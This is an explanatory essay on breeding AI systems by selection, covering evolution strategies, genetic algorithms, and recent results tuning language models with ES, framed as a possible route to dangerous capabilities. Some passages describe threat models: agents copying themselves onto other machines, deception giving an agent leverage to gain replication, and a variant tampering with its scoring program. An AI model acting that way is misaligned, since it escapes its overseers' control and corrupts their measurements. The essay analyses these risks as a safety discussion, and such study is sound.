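# Evolving tactical and strategic behaviour in AI by selection, as a route to dangerous capabilities

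## What does it mean to breed an AI for tactics and strategy?

Evolutionary methods in artificial intelligence (AI) improve a system much as a farmer improves a herd. A computer produces many variants of the system and gives each one a score, called its fitness, for how well it does a task. It then copies the high scorers and discards the rest, which is called selection. The copies include small changes, and the process repeats with them. Researchers have experimented with digital evolution for decades. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) name several recent systems that follow the same principle, including AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI models propose the changes.

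Fitness can be anything a computer can measure, including success in conflict, such as games won, aircraft shot down in a simulator, or opponents fooled. If people keep copying whichever AI systems fight and plan best, they might end up with systems that could do severe harm or that they cannot control.

### Three conditions and one generation

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions a population must meet to evolve by natural selection (quoted in full in Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, 2026). Its members must differ from one another (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential copying). Offspring must resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed (heredity).

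The conditions for evolution by selection do not require genes or living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI agents, arguing that agents could differ in their goals and planning ability, and that people will copy the accurate and efficient ones more often. Hendrycks also argues that heredity does not require exact copying, since a model trained from scratch still inherits something from an older one if the developer reuses its design and data. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) holds that modern AI systems already meet the conditions. That is probably right, but it is a weak claim, because the conditions determine only whether a population will change, not what it will change into.

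A simple example of breeding starts with twenty agents in a duelling game, where an agent is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions. A list of numbers determines how each agent plays, and the first twenty lists are random. Every agent plays every other agent once, for a total of 190 games, and an agent's fitness is the share of its nineteen games that it wins. The breeder's program discards the fifteen least fit agents, keeps the fittest one unchanged, and fills the other nineteen places with altered copies of the top five. To make each copy, it picks one of the five at random and shifts every number slightly, so that 0.42 might become 0.45 or 0.40. This random shift is one kind of mutation operator, the general term for any procedure that produces altered copies. Most shifts make the agent play worse or have no noticeable effect, but a few help, and the next round of games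 will reveal some of those. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) describes almost exactly this procedure.

A useful habit can spread very quickly this way. Suppose one agent in the first generation backs away when its ammunition runs low, and this puts it in the top five. About four of the next twenty agents will inherit the habit. If those four then take four of the five breeding places, about sixteen agents will have it in the third generation. The habit spreads this fast because only five of the twenty agents breed. Arthur gives the standard formula for gentler selection, in which a variant with share $p$ of the population and a copying advantage $s$ gains $sp(1-p)/(1+sp)$ per generation. With an advantage of 10 percent, a variant would go from 5 percent of the population to about 5.5 percent in one generation, compared with 5 to 20 percent for the habit in the duelling game.

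Win rates can be misleading, though. If all twenty agents were equally good and every game were a coin toss, one or two of them would still win thirteen or more of their nineteen games, and the breeder would copy agents that were merely lucky. *Deep Neuroevolution* guards against this by scoring the leading candidates over thirty further runs each before choosing which one to carry over unchanged. Win rates are also relative. Each win is another agent's loss, so, leaving draws aside, the population's average stays at 50 percent however much the agents improve. Measuring progress therefore requires games against outside opponents or stored ancestors.

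Such a crude procedure can work because it keeps partial successes. Arthur works through an example from Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who guessed a whole new combination every second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to open it, but someone who could leave each correct wheel in place would need about ten minutes. The example overstates how well selection would work in a contest against other players, because the lock has one fixed answer and the guesser learns at once which letters are right. It still shows what heredity contributes. Arthur also lets the correct wheels slip occasionally, and above a critical rate of slipping the search is effectively random again.

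### What an AI system can pass on

In much of modern AI, the list of numbers consists of the weights of a neural network. The network takes in numbers, such as the position and speed of an opponent, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple curve. It repeats this through many layers until it produces numbers that represent an action or a prediction. Changing the weights can change the action that the same input leads to. A small game-playing network may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have many billions.

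Developers usually find good weights by gradient training rather than breeding. Gradient training uses calculus to work out, for all the weights at once, how a small change to each would affect the score, and then adjusts them to improve it. If the score rises by 3 points for each unit added to one weight and falls by 1 point for each unit added to another, a small step might add 0.03 to the first and subtract 0.01 from the second. Many such steps turn a random network into a useful one. Selection needs only the score, not the calculus.

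Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. *Evolutionary Methods for Policy Search* (Fragkiadaki, 2021) describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and meets a new state. The agent learns by becoming more likely to take actions that lead to reward. Most reinforcement learning uses gradients to do this, so a news story about an AI that taught itself to win by playing millions of games usually describes gradient training, not breeding.

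A language model is a neural network trained by gradient descent on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Further training makes it follow instructions. By itself it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that let it take a series of steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made substantial progress with agents that carry out longer tasks more reliably and with less human oversight.

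A breeder can work on any of these layers. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the underlying model, its prompts and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects the parts, and treats all of these as open to change. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists similar things that can persist from one version to the next, including program code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a finished model). A breeder can also leave the weights to gradient training and breed the training settings, such as the size of each training step. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, notes that these settings strongly affect performance and that people often tune them by hand, but that many recent projects evolve them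 instead.

The choice of layer also limits the choice of mutation operator. Adding random noise works for weights, but it mostly turns a paragraph of English instructions into gibberish. Someone who breeds prompts or code therefore needs more careful edits, and may ask a language model to write the changed copy.

### Tactics, strategy and dangerous capability

Tactical behaviour means making good moves within an encounter. In a simulated dogfight, a pilot with an enemy close behind may brake sharply so that the pursuer flies past and becomes the target. Strategic behaviour means planning over time against others who also plan. In a long game of territory and armies, a player might spend the early turns building factories instead of soldiers while seeking a deal with the neighbour most likely to attack, knowing that the neighbour is also considering one.

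Tactics and strategy overlap, and selection makes them harder to tell apart because it acts on results, which can look strategic without any planning behind them. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without planning. Likewise, an evolved agent may have a long sequence of moves that beats every opponent its ancestors met, yet be unable to work out what to do against a new one. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because a fixed routine is unlikely to be much use outside the arena that shaped it, while an ability to plan might carry over to other settings.

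A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody could control it. Examples include autonomous hacking, large-scale deception and military planning. The term covers what a system can do, whether or not it tends to do it. Beating every human at a board game is not a dangerous capability, even if the game has a military theme. An agent that wins a simplified tank game through a quirk in the simulator may have learned nothing that works outside it.

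### Who controls the copying

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. According to the abstract of their 2026 paper on evolvable AI, reproduced by The Living Library, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction in a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open environments and control erodes. The duelling game is a breeder scenario because somebody wrote the rule about the best five and owns the computer on which the copies run. It would become an ecosystem scenario if variants spread by their own success, for instance by copying themselves onto other machines, with nobody deciding which ones to copy.

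An essay on the website Human Progress defines domestication by control over reproduction, and by that standard house cats are only partly domesticated. The essay also discusses dogs, which breeders have generally selected strongly against aggression. In breeds such as pit bulls, they selected for aggression, but toward other animals and not the owner. Breeding AI systems for success in conflict is more like breeding pit bulls. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that evolution does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People who breed AI systems for victory control their reproduction, at least at first, but selection for victory is one of the less reassuring pressures.

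Some cases fall in between. Hendrycks imagines companies with weaker AI designs copying the stronger designs of their rivals. A person would decide on each act of copying, but nobody would choose the direction of the whole process. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich treat the difference as one of degree, with evolution becoming less typically Darwinian as foresighted agents direct more of it. They also concede, in *The Selfish Machine*, that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

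Deliberate selection for tactics and strategy begins, by definition, as a breeder scenario. These writers disputed in 2026 whether it can become an ecosystem scenario, and the question is still open. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, sketch a path in which deception gives an agent leverage over people, which it might use to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Rana and Singh suggest asking whether an AI system can "become a lineage", which would require five properties. The system would need to create new instances of itself, keep something that later versions inherit, have a source of changes, face a pressure that sorts the variants, and have access to an outside environment such as a web browser or cloud computers. Twenty agents in a sealed simulator have inheritance, change and sorting, but they cannot start copies of themselves or reach anything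 outside the simulator.

### Three claims that can come apart

The fear that someone could breed a dangerous AI rests on three claims. The first is that after many generations of selection, agents play better than their ancestors did, by some measure from outside the population. The second is that selection produces abilities that gradient training misses, or produces the same abilities with less compute. The third is that the resulting AI is dangerous or hard to control. People can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for the others.

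Selection could produce a capable AI and still offer no advantage over other methods. Suppose a breeding programme produces an excellent simulated fighter pilot, and reinforcement learning produces one just as good with a hundredth of the computation. Anyone who wanted such a pilot would have no reason to repeat the breeding. To show that selection adds something, an experimenter has to run both methods on the same problem with comparable resources, which is much more work than plotting the bred systems' rising scores.

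An advantage over gradient training does not make selection dangerous. Selection might, for example, turn out to be the best known way of designing timetables. A bred system could also be dangerous where selection has no advantage, if gradient training would have led to the same ability. A ban on breeding would then do little to reduce the danger.

Control depends heavily on what the fitness score measures, as the model in Lo and Zhao's paper illustrates. Each lineage inherits a probability of taking one of two actions, and does best when that probability matches how often the action succeeds. If the action succeeds seven times in ten but the evaluator scores variants as if it succeeded nine times in ten, the population converges on taking it nine times in ten. Producing more variants per generation speeds up this convergence, and the measured score improves throughout. This is a theorem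 about a very simple model, not an experiment, but it describes a case in which selection works as designed and moves steadily towards the wrong behaviour.

Danger and loss of control can also occur separately. Someone who wants an autonomous hacking agent, and gets one by scoring variants on their successful break-ins, has not lost control of it, and the harm falls on other people. A variant that wins by tampering with the scoring program may be useless as a weapon but still very hard to contain.

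## How does selection find improvements, and what does it cost compared with following a gradient?

The breeder in the duelling game must try a change to learn whether it helps, while gradient training calculates which changes will help. Evolution strategies (ES), a family of evolutionary methods, use random trials to estimate the gradient, which makes it possible to calculate how much computation the trials take.

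### From random trials to a direction

ES works on one network at a time, with a list of weights $\theta$ and a score $F(\theta)$. For each trial, the computer draws a list of random numbers $\epsilon$, one for each weight, from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies them by a small noise size $\sigma$, adds them to the weights and measures the altered network's score, $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)$. After $N$ trials, it averages the results to shift the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. It then discards all the altered networks, even the best one, unlike the breeder in the duelling game, which keeps whole agents.

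To see why this average points somewhere useful, consider the mean score of all the altered networks that the noise could produce, $J(\theta)=E[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]$, where $E$ stands for the average over the noise. Shifting $\theta$ does not make any particular network better or worse. It only makes the noise more likely to land on some networks and less likely to land on others. The probability of landing near a network $x$ is proportional to $e^{-|x-\theta|^2/2\sigma^2}$. Calculus shows that, as $\theta$ shifts, this probability changes at a relative rate of $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which is the same as $\epsilon/\sigma$. Multiplying each score by that rate and averaging gives the gradient of $J$:

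$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,E\left[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

The right-hand side contains scores and random numbers but no derivative of $F$, so anyone who can run the network can estimate it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, did so at OpenAI by averaging over a finite number of trials. They ran the trials in pairs, adding the noise in one and subtracting the same noise in the other. With $N$ pairs, the estimate is

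$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-F(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\right]\epsilon_i$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. In the earlier example of two weights, where one raised the score by 3 points per unit and the other lowered it by 1, the true gradient is (3, −1). A pair of trials along the direction (1, 0.5) gives a slope of 2.5, and multiplying this by the direction gives (2.5, 1.25). A second pair along (0.5, −1) also gives a slope of 2.5, which yields (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two results is (1.875, −0.625), which points in the same direction as (3, −1). Two pairs are enough here because there are only two weights and the test directions are equally long and at right angles. Random directions rarely meet the second condition, and a real network has far more weights than the number of trials anyone will run.

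The noise also smooths the score, which matters a lot for games. Suppose an agent wins if a certain weight is above 0.5 and loses otherwise. At 0.4 the true gradient is zero, because a tiny change to the weight still loses. But with a noise size of 0.1, about 16 percent of the altered agents win, and shifting the weight to 0.45 would raise that to 31 percent, so ES can detect a slope even where the score is flat.

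How closely ES follows the true gradient depends on the size of the noise. According to *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), ES in problems with many weights is approximately equivalent to finite differences, the textbook method of estimating a slope by making a small change and measuring the result. Both approximate the true gradient when the noise is small, but with larger noise ES follows the gradient of the smoothed score, which can point in a different direction. The total shift across all the weights is also much larger than $\sigma$, the noise size per weight. Its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for a network with $d$ weights, so a noise size of 0.001 per weight shifts a network with a million weights by a length of about 1.

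If the noise is small enough, ES follows the gradient indirectly, so there is little reason to expect it to find abilities that gradient training would miss. A genetic algorithm, which copies whole winners as the duelling game does, can search more widely. If its mutations are tiny, its survivors also tend to drift along the gradient. But it can also make large jumps or use crossover, in which a child takes some of its weights from one parent and the rest from another. Either can move a lineage from one good region to another across weights that score badly, which a small step along the gradient cannot do. Most large jumps break the network, however, so searching more widely doesn't guarantee better results.

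### The price of many weights

ES has to find one good direction among as many independent directions as there are weights. The number of trials this takes is easiest to calculate when the score is linear near $\theta$. If we choose units so that the true gradient $g$ has length 1, each pair of trials measures $u$, the component of its noise $\epsilon$ along $g$, and contributes $u\epsilon$ to the estimate.

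On average, the estimate has a length of 1 along the true gradient, because the average of $u^2$ is 1. It also contains a great deal of movement in other directions. The average squared length of a single contribution $u\epsilon$ is $d+2$, while two different contributions overlap by 1 on average. The average squared length of the whole estimate is therefore

$$\frac{(d+2)+(N-1)}{N}=\frac{N+d+1}{N}$$

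Dividing the squared useful part, 1, by this total gives the approximate squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

$$\cos^2\approx\frac{N}{N+d+1}$$

The cosine is 1 when the estimate points in the same direction as the gradient and 0 when the two are at right angles, in which case a small step does not improve the score. With 30 pairs of trials and 1,000 weights, the squared cosine is 30/1,031, or about 0.029, and the angle is about 80 degrees. With a billion weights, the squared cosine is about 0.00000003 and the angle is 89.99 degrees, so almost all of the movement is irrelevant to the score.

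A poor direction does not have to stop progress, since the useful part of each step still points uphill on average. The trouble is that the irrelevant part grows with it, and on a curved surface it does damage. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), which analyses a cheaper variant of ES, works out what happens on the simplest curved surface, a round bowl in which the aim is to reach the bottom. After a step of size $\eta$, the expected squared distance from the bottom is the old one multiplied by

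$$1-2\eta+\eta^2\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{N}\right)$$

For the noise described here, $\kappa$ is $d+1$. The exact gradient would reach the bottom in one step of size 1. The best step size for ES is $N/(N+d+1)$, and each step removes that same fraction of the squared distance to the bottom. With 30 pairs and 1,000 weights, ES needs about 24 steps, or about 1,400 trials, to halve the squared distance. With a billion weights, it needs 23 million steps, or about 1.4 billion trials.

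Running more trials per step gives a better direction but does not greatly reduce the total number of trials. As long as each step uses far fewer trials than there are weights, halving the squared distance takes about 1.4 trials per weight, however the breeder divides them into steps. By comparison, computing the gradient with backpropagation, the standard procedure that works backwards through the network's layers, takes roughly three times as much computation as one trial. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) describes plain ES as needing many samples and scaling poorly with the number of weights.

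### Weights that hardly matter

The round bowl is close to a worst case, because a random shift in any direction makes the score worse. In many real problems, though, the score depends strongly on a few combinations of weights and hardly at all on the rest. The number of combinations that matter is the problem's effective dimension.

Suppose a network has a billion weights but only 1,000 of them affect the score. The other weights wander at random, but ES makes exactly the same progress as it would on a network with only those 1,000 weights, and halves the squared distance in 24 steps instead of 23 million. The same holds when the directions that matter are combinations of many weights. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) proposes a way for an evolution strategy to estimate which directions matter while it runs. The gradient is zero along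 redundant directions, so their signal-to-noise ratio is also zero.

Salimans and colleagues give a simpler example. If a model predicts one number from a list of inputs, feeding it every input twice doubles its number of weights but makes the problem no harder. With the noise size and the learning rate halved, ES behaves exactly as before. They also found that larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones on Atari games, which they would not have expected if the difficulty of the search depended only on the number of weights.

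Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, express the same idea as a formula. With $N$ trials and a step size of $\alpha$, the random part of an ES step costs about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}[Q]$$

points of score. Here $\operatorname{tr}[Q]$ is the total curvature, which measures how sharply the score falls away from its present value, added up over all directions. Flat directions add nothing to the total, however many there are. For a language model with 7 billion weights and 30 trials per step, they calculate that ES moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. Yet the model still improves, and ES with about 30 trials per step now works on language models with billions of weights, as Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Best Guess*.

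Gradient training also provides evidence that some problems have a very low effective dimension. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a language model with 7.6 billion weights to solve mathematics problems, but let training adjust only 13 numbers, each of which shifted many weights together. The model's score on a test of 500 problems rose from 64.6 to 74.6 percent, compared with 78.2 percent when training could adjust every weight. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics, though, so the experiment shows only that a few adjustments can bring out or sharpen an existing ability. Building an ability to plan from random weights may have a much higher effective dimension. Nobody can work out a problem's effective dimension from the size of the network, so it is hard to predict whether a particular skill can be bred with the available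 compute.

### How much a win or a loss can teach

We can also compare the methods by how much information they get from each trial. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Keeping the better half of a population answers one such question about each candidate, so it supplies at most one bit per candidate.

The duelling game's breeder keeps five agents out of twenty. There are 15,504 ways to do this, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. If the agents had 5,000 weights and each had to be right to a precision of 8 bits, a good agent would contain 40,000 bits. Supplying them at 14 bits per generation would take nearly 2,900 generations, even if no information were wasted. Many weights need less precision, which lowers the total, but some information is lost when agents win by luck. ES can extract more information from the same trials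 because it also uses the order of the candidates, and a full ranking of twenty agents carries up to 61 bits.

An agent with only one parent cannot inherit all 14 bits. Its line of ancestors passed one test per generation, and being in the top quarter is worth two bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post about biology, uses the same reasoning. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, one child in eight passes the test, which would limit evolution to 3 bits per generation.

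Inheriting from more than one parent can change this, as the physicist David MacKay showed in a 1999 paper and a later textbook. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each either right or wrong. Fitness is the number of right positions, and each counts as one bit of acquired information. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If it comes from recombination, the biological term for crossover, the population can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation.

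With 10,000 positions set at random, a typical genome has about 5,000 right, give or take 50. The fitter half has about 40 more right than the population average. Without recombination, later generations soon consist of near-copies of a few winners and differ too little for selection to repeat that gain. Recombination mixes the right positions from different winners, so the children vary almost as much as their parents' generation did, and selection can gain a similar amount again.

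MacKay's result rests on strong assumptions. The population has to be large enough to keep useful variants from disappearing by chance, and every position has to contribute to fitness independently. Real genes often interact, so a variant that helps in one genome may do harm in another. This problem is severe in neural networks. Two networks can play equally well while using different parts for the same job, so a child with half the weights of each may not be able to play at all. MacKay's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much crossover will help neural networks.

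Within his model, however, the advantage of recombination is real. The forum post's addendum reports that a simulation with recombination failed to match the limit the post had argued for. A second version of the program suggested that the amount of genetic information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's result leads to the same relationship. If mutation spoils a fraction $m$ of the positions each generation, selection can replace the $mG$ losses only while they are no greater than about $\sqrt{G}$, so the genome can have up to about $1/m^2$ positions.

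ES gets a similar benefit by combining the results of all its trials in each step. It also relies on a similar assumption, that the effects of different changes add up, but this is more reasonable for small changes to one network than for mixtures of two unrelated networks. When Dailey and colleagues instead used only the best of 30 random changes, scaled down to the size of a normal ES step, the model still improved but did clearly worse than with the combined step.

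### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, receives far more information than selection does. Each correct word from a vocabulary of 50,000 supplies up to 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-word answer could supply 15,600. The real figure is lower, because a model that can already guess most of the words learns little from them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of training one model on another's word-by-word guidance, also argues that counting words can greatly overstate the useful signal. Different words may require nearly the same change to the weights, or changes that are specific to one answer.

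Reinforcement learning in a game of conflict has no correct answers to copy. If the only reward is a win or a loss, each game supplies at most one bit of information, the same limit as for selection. Morris and colleagues describe this limit for mathematics problems, where a reward for right answers supplies at most one bit per attempt. A game supplies a full bit only when a win and a loss are equally likely. If an agent wins, or loses, only one game in a hundred, each game supplies about 0.08 bits on average. Gradient training therefore has a smaller advantage over selection for learning to win conflicts than it has when there are examples to imitate.

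Reinforcement learning still makes better use of the bit in one respect, because it records which actions the agent took and can calculate how each weight affected the probability of each action. After a win, it can adjust all the weights to make those actions more likely. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that, when rewards have only two values, such updates look like supervised training on the model's own outputs. ES uses only the fact that one random change to the whole network was followed by a win.

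Assigning credit to individual actions can also go wrong. If an agent makes 1,000 moves and wins because of one of them, the simplest form of reinforcement learning rewards all 1,000. Salimans and colleagues show that the random error in its gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions when each action is only weakly correlated with the result. The error for ES grows with the number of weights but does not depend on the number of actions, because ES adds noise to the weights once for the whole game. ES therefore looks best when games are long and the effective dimension is low.

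Developers of reinforcement learning can reduce the error by giving less weight to distant rewards, or by training a second network to predict how well a game is going, so that a good move earns credit before the game ends. Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have worked well, but warn that they can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. That bias could matter in a long war game, where an early decision to build factories pays off hundreds of moves later.

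### OpenAI's experiments of 2017

Salimans and colleagues tested whether ES could compete with the reinforcement learning of the time. They trained networks to control simulated robots and to play 51 Atari video games. Many processors tested different random changes to the networks at once. The researchers used each trial's rank instead of its raw score to limit the influence of extreme scores.

Their main innovation was a way to coordinate the processors with little communication. Each processor had the random seeds of all the others (the starting numbers for generating random sequences) and could use them to reconstruct every change the others had tried, so the processors only had to send each other their scores. Conventional training on several machines typically sends whole gradients, which would take about 4 megabytes per update for a network with a million weights, instead of a few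 bytes. On one 18-core machine, ES took about 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. With 80 times as many cores (1,440), it took 10 minutes, about 66 times faster.

On most Atari games, ES needed between 3 and 10 times as much data to match A3C, a reinforcement learning method published in 2016. When both methods were given about the same amount of computation, ES trained on 1 billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million, and ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Results varied more on simulated robots. ES needed nearly 8 times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, to learn a two-legged walk, but only 0.3 times as much to learn to swim. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units for the robots, and the reinforcement learning methods are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how ES would compare with the best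 methods today.

ES could play more frames for the same computation because it does not use backpropagation. Salimans and colleagues estimate that this saves about two thirds of the computation per game, and possibly a much larger share of the memory. Avoiding backpropagation also lets ES train systems that contain steps with no useful derivative, such as a hard choice between two options. Since ES uses only the final score, the timing of rewards within a game does not matter. When the researchers varied how often the agent could act in Pong, which changes the number of decisions per game, learning took about 100 updates at every setting.

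ES may also explore differently from TRPO. In the experiments, some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO. This was an informal observation on one task, and an unusual gait is not necessarily a better one.

How well ES worked also depended on how the researchers built the network, because selection can only choose among behaviours that the mutations produce. In some Atari games, randomly altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so the trials provided almost no information. The researchers had to change the network to make it respond more strongly to the image.

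The extra practice is feasible in an Atari game, where a trial takes very little computation. It is a much bigger obstacle when each trial needs a real aircraft or a human opponent. Repeating biological evolution on a computer would be even more demanding, since every trial would be a simulated lifetime.

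## Can selection tune the weights of large language models?

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, successfully tuned a large language model with evolution strategies (ES), using 30 trials per step. Researchers had generally assumed that ES could not tune models this large. Earlier projects had used thousands of trials per step on networks with a few million weights, whereas language models have billions.

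The researchers tuned seven existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, to solve Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few numbers to combine into a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each randomly altered model always gave its most likely answer, so differences in score came only from the weights.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO, now a standard choice, samples several answers to the same question and uses gradients to make the better-than-average ones more likely. ES did best on all seven models, raising accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. ES raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 percent, while neither reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5 percent.

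All three methods scored the same number of practice answers, but they may not have used the same amount of computation, because GRPO also runs backpropagation and ES adds fresh noise to every weight for every trial. The researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used one fixed set for ES, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

A second laboratory got a different result. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES program against another implementation of GRPO, using two small models and four tasks. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. Both laboratories tested these two models on Countdown:

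| Model | Laboratory | ES (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two laboratories' GRPO scores on the Qwen model differ by more than 40 points, a larger gap than either laboratory found between the two methods. Some of the difference may arise because Abdi and colleagues reported the best score reached during training, while Qiu and colleagues reported the score at the end. But the first laboratory's GRPO runs probably fell well short of what the method can do.

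Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, searched for good settings for both ES and GRPO on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. After 100 steps, it led on three but trailed by nearly 7 points on chemistry questions. ES can therefore tune a language model about as well as reinforcement learning, but it isn't clearly better at getting a single answer right.

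### Making each trial cheaper

Each step uses only thirty trials, partly because the trials are hard to run efficiently. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs about 16.8 million random numbers per trial, and a graphics processor (GPU) works inefficiently when every trial uses a different matrix.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced both costs with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it draws one random number for each row and one for each column, then multiplies them to fill in the table. This takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. If $M$ is the original matrix, $a$ and $b$ are the two random lists and $u$ is the layer's input, the altered layer computes

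$$(M+\sigma ab^{\top})u = Mu+\sigma(b^{\top}u)\,a$$

The term $Mu$ uses the same matrix in every trial, so the GPU can calculate it for thousands of trials together. The other term multiplies $b$ by the input to get a single number and scales $a$ by it, which takes very little work. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. Training reached up to 91 percent of the speed of simply running the model.

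Noise of this kind is very restricted, because every row of the table is a multiple of every other row. The restriction mostly disappears when ES adds up many trials, since a sum of enough such tables can take any form. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* calculates that, for matrices 4,096 wide, the shortcut adds 0.098 percent to the random error of the estimate, assuming the score is roughly linear near the current weights. It also proposes comparing each trial with the average of the others instead of a mirror-image trial, which halves the number of trials per direction. Given the same time, this version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments and significantly worse in none.

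Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown with EGGROLL and with GRPO, using the same hardware and time for each. EGGROLL reached 35 percent and GRPO 23 percent. Gradient training must store intermediate results for backpropagation, so GRPO could generate only 64 answers at once on the GPU, compared with 1,024 for EGGROLL. The model was an RWKV, a design that needs little memory per answer and therefore suits large populations. On the more common Qwen models, the two methods performed similarly.

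The memory saving could matter more than the speed. EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on competition mathematics problems from 13 to 30 percent, using 32 GPUs for 12 hours, in a setting where GRPO did not fit in memory. Someone whose hardware can run a model but not train it with gradients may be able to tune it with ES.

### One good answer or many different ones

Accuracy on a single attempt can hide a difference between the methods. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 percent of the time. With 20 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, its accuracy rises from 30 to 50 percent, but it can solve only one however often it tries.

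Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. They sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@3 is 53 percent. The average of pass@k over many problems measures the share the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

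Hayes and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, compared reinforcement learning with ES by measuring coverage on mathematics problems in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school-level problems, reinforcement learning was usually better with one attempt, the methods were about equal with two attempts, and ES was better with more. With enough attempts, some models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than they had before training, which never happened with ES.

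They also counted the problems that a model with 7 billion weights gained or lost the ability to solve through training. Over three sets of harder problems, ES gained 84 and lost 24, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. So ES-trained models solve some problems that models trained by reinforcement learning miss, although the reverse also happens. In more than a quarter of the losses under reinforcement learning, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. On these harder problems, the researchers compared their ES models with published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

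*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern from an independent group. The group gave ES 32 trials per step and GRPO 8 answers per question, which used about the same amount of computation. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more, but ES had better average coverage at 16 and 32 attempts. After training on the easier problems, GRPO had lower coverage than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

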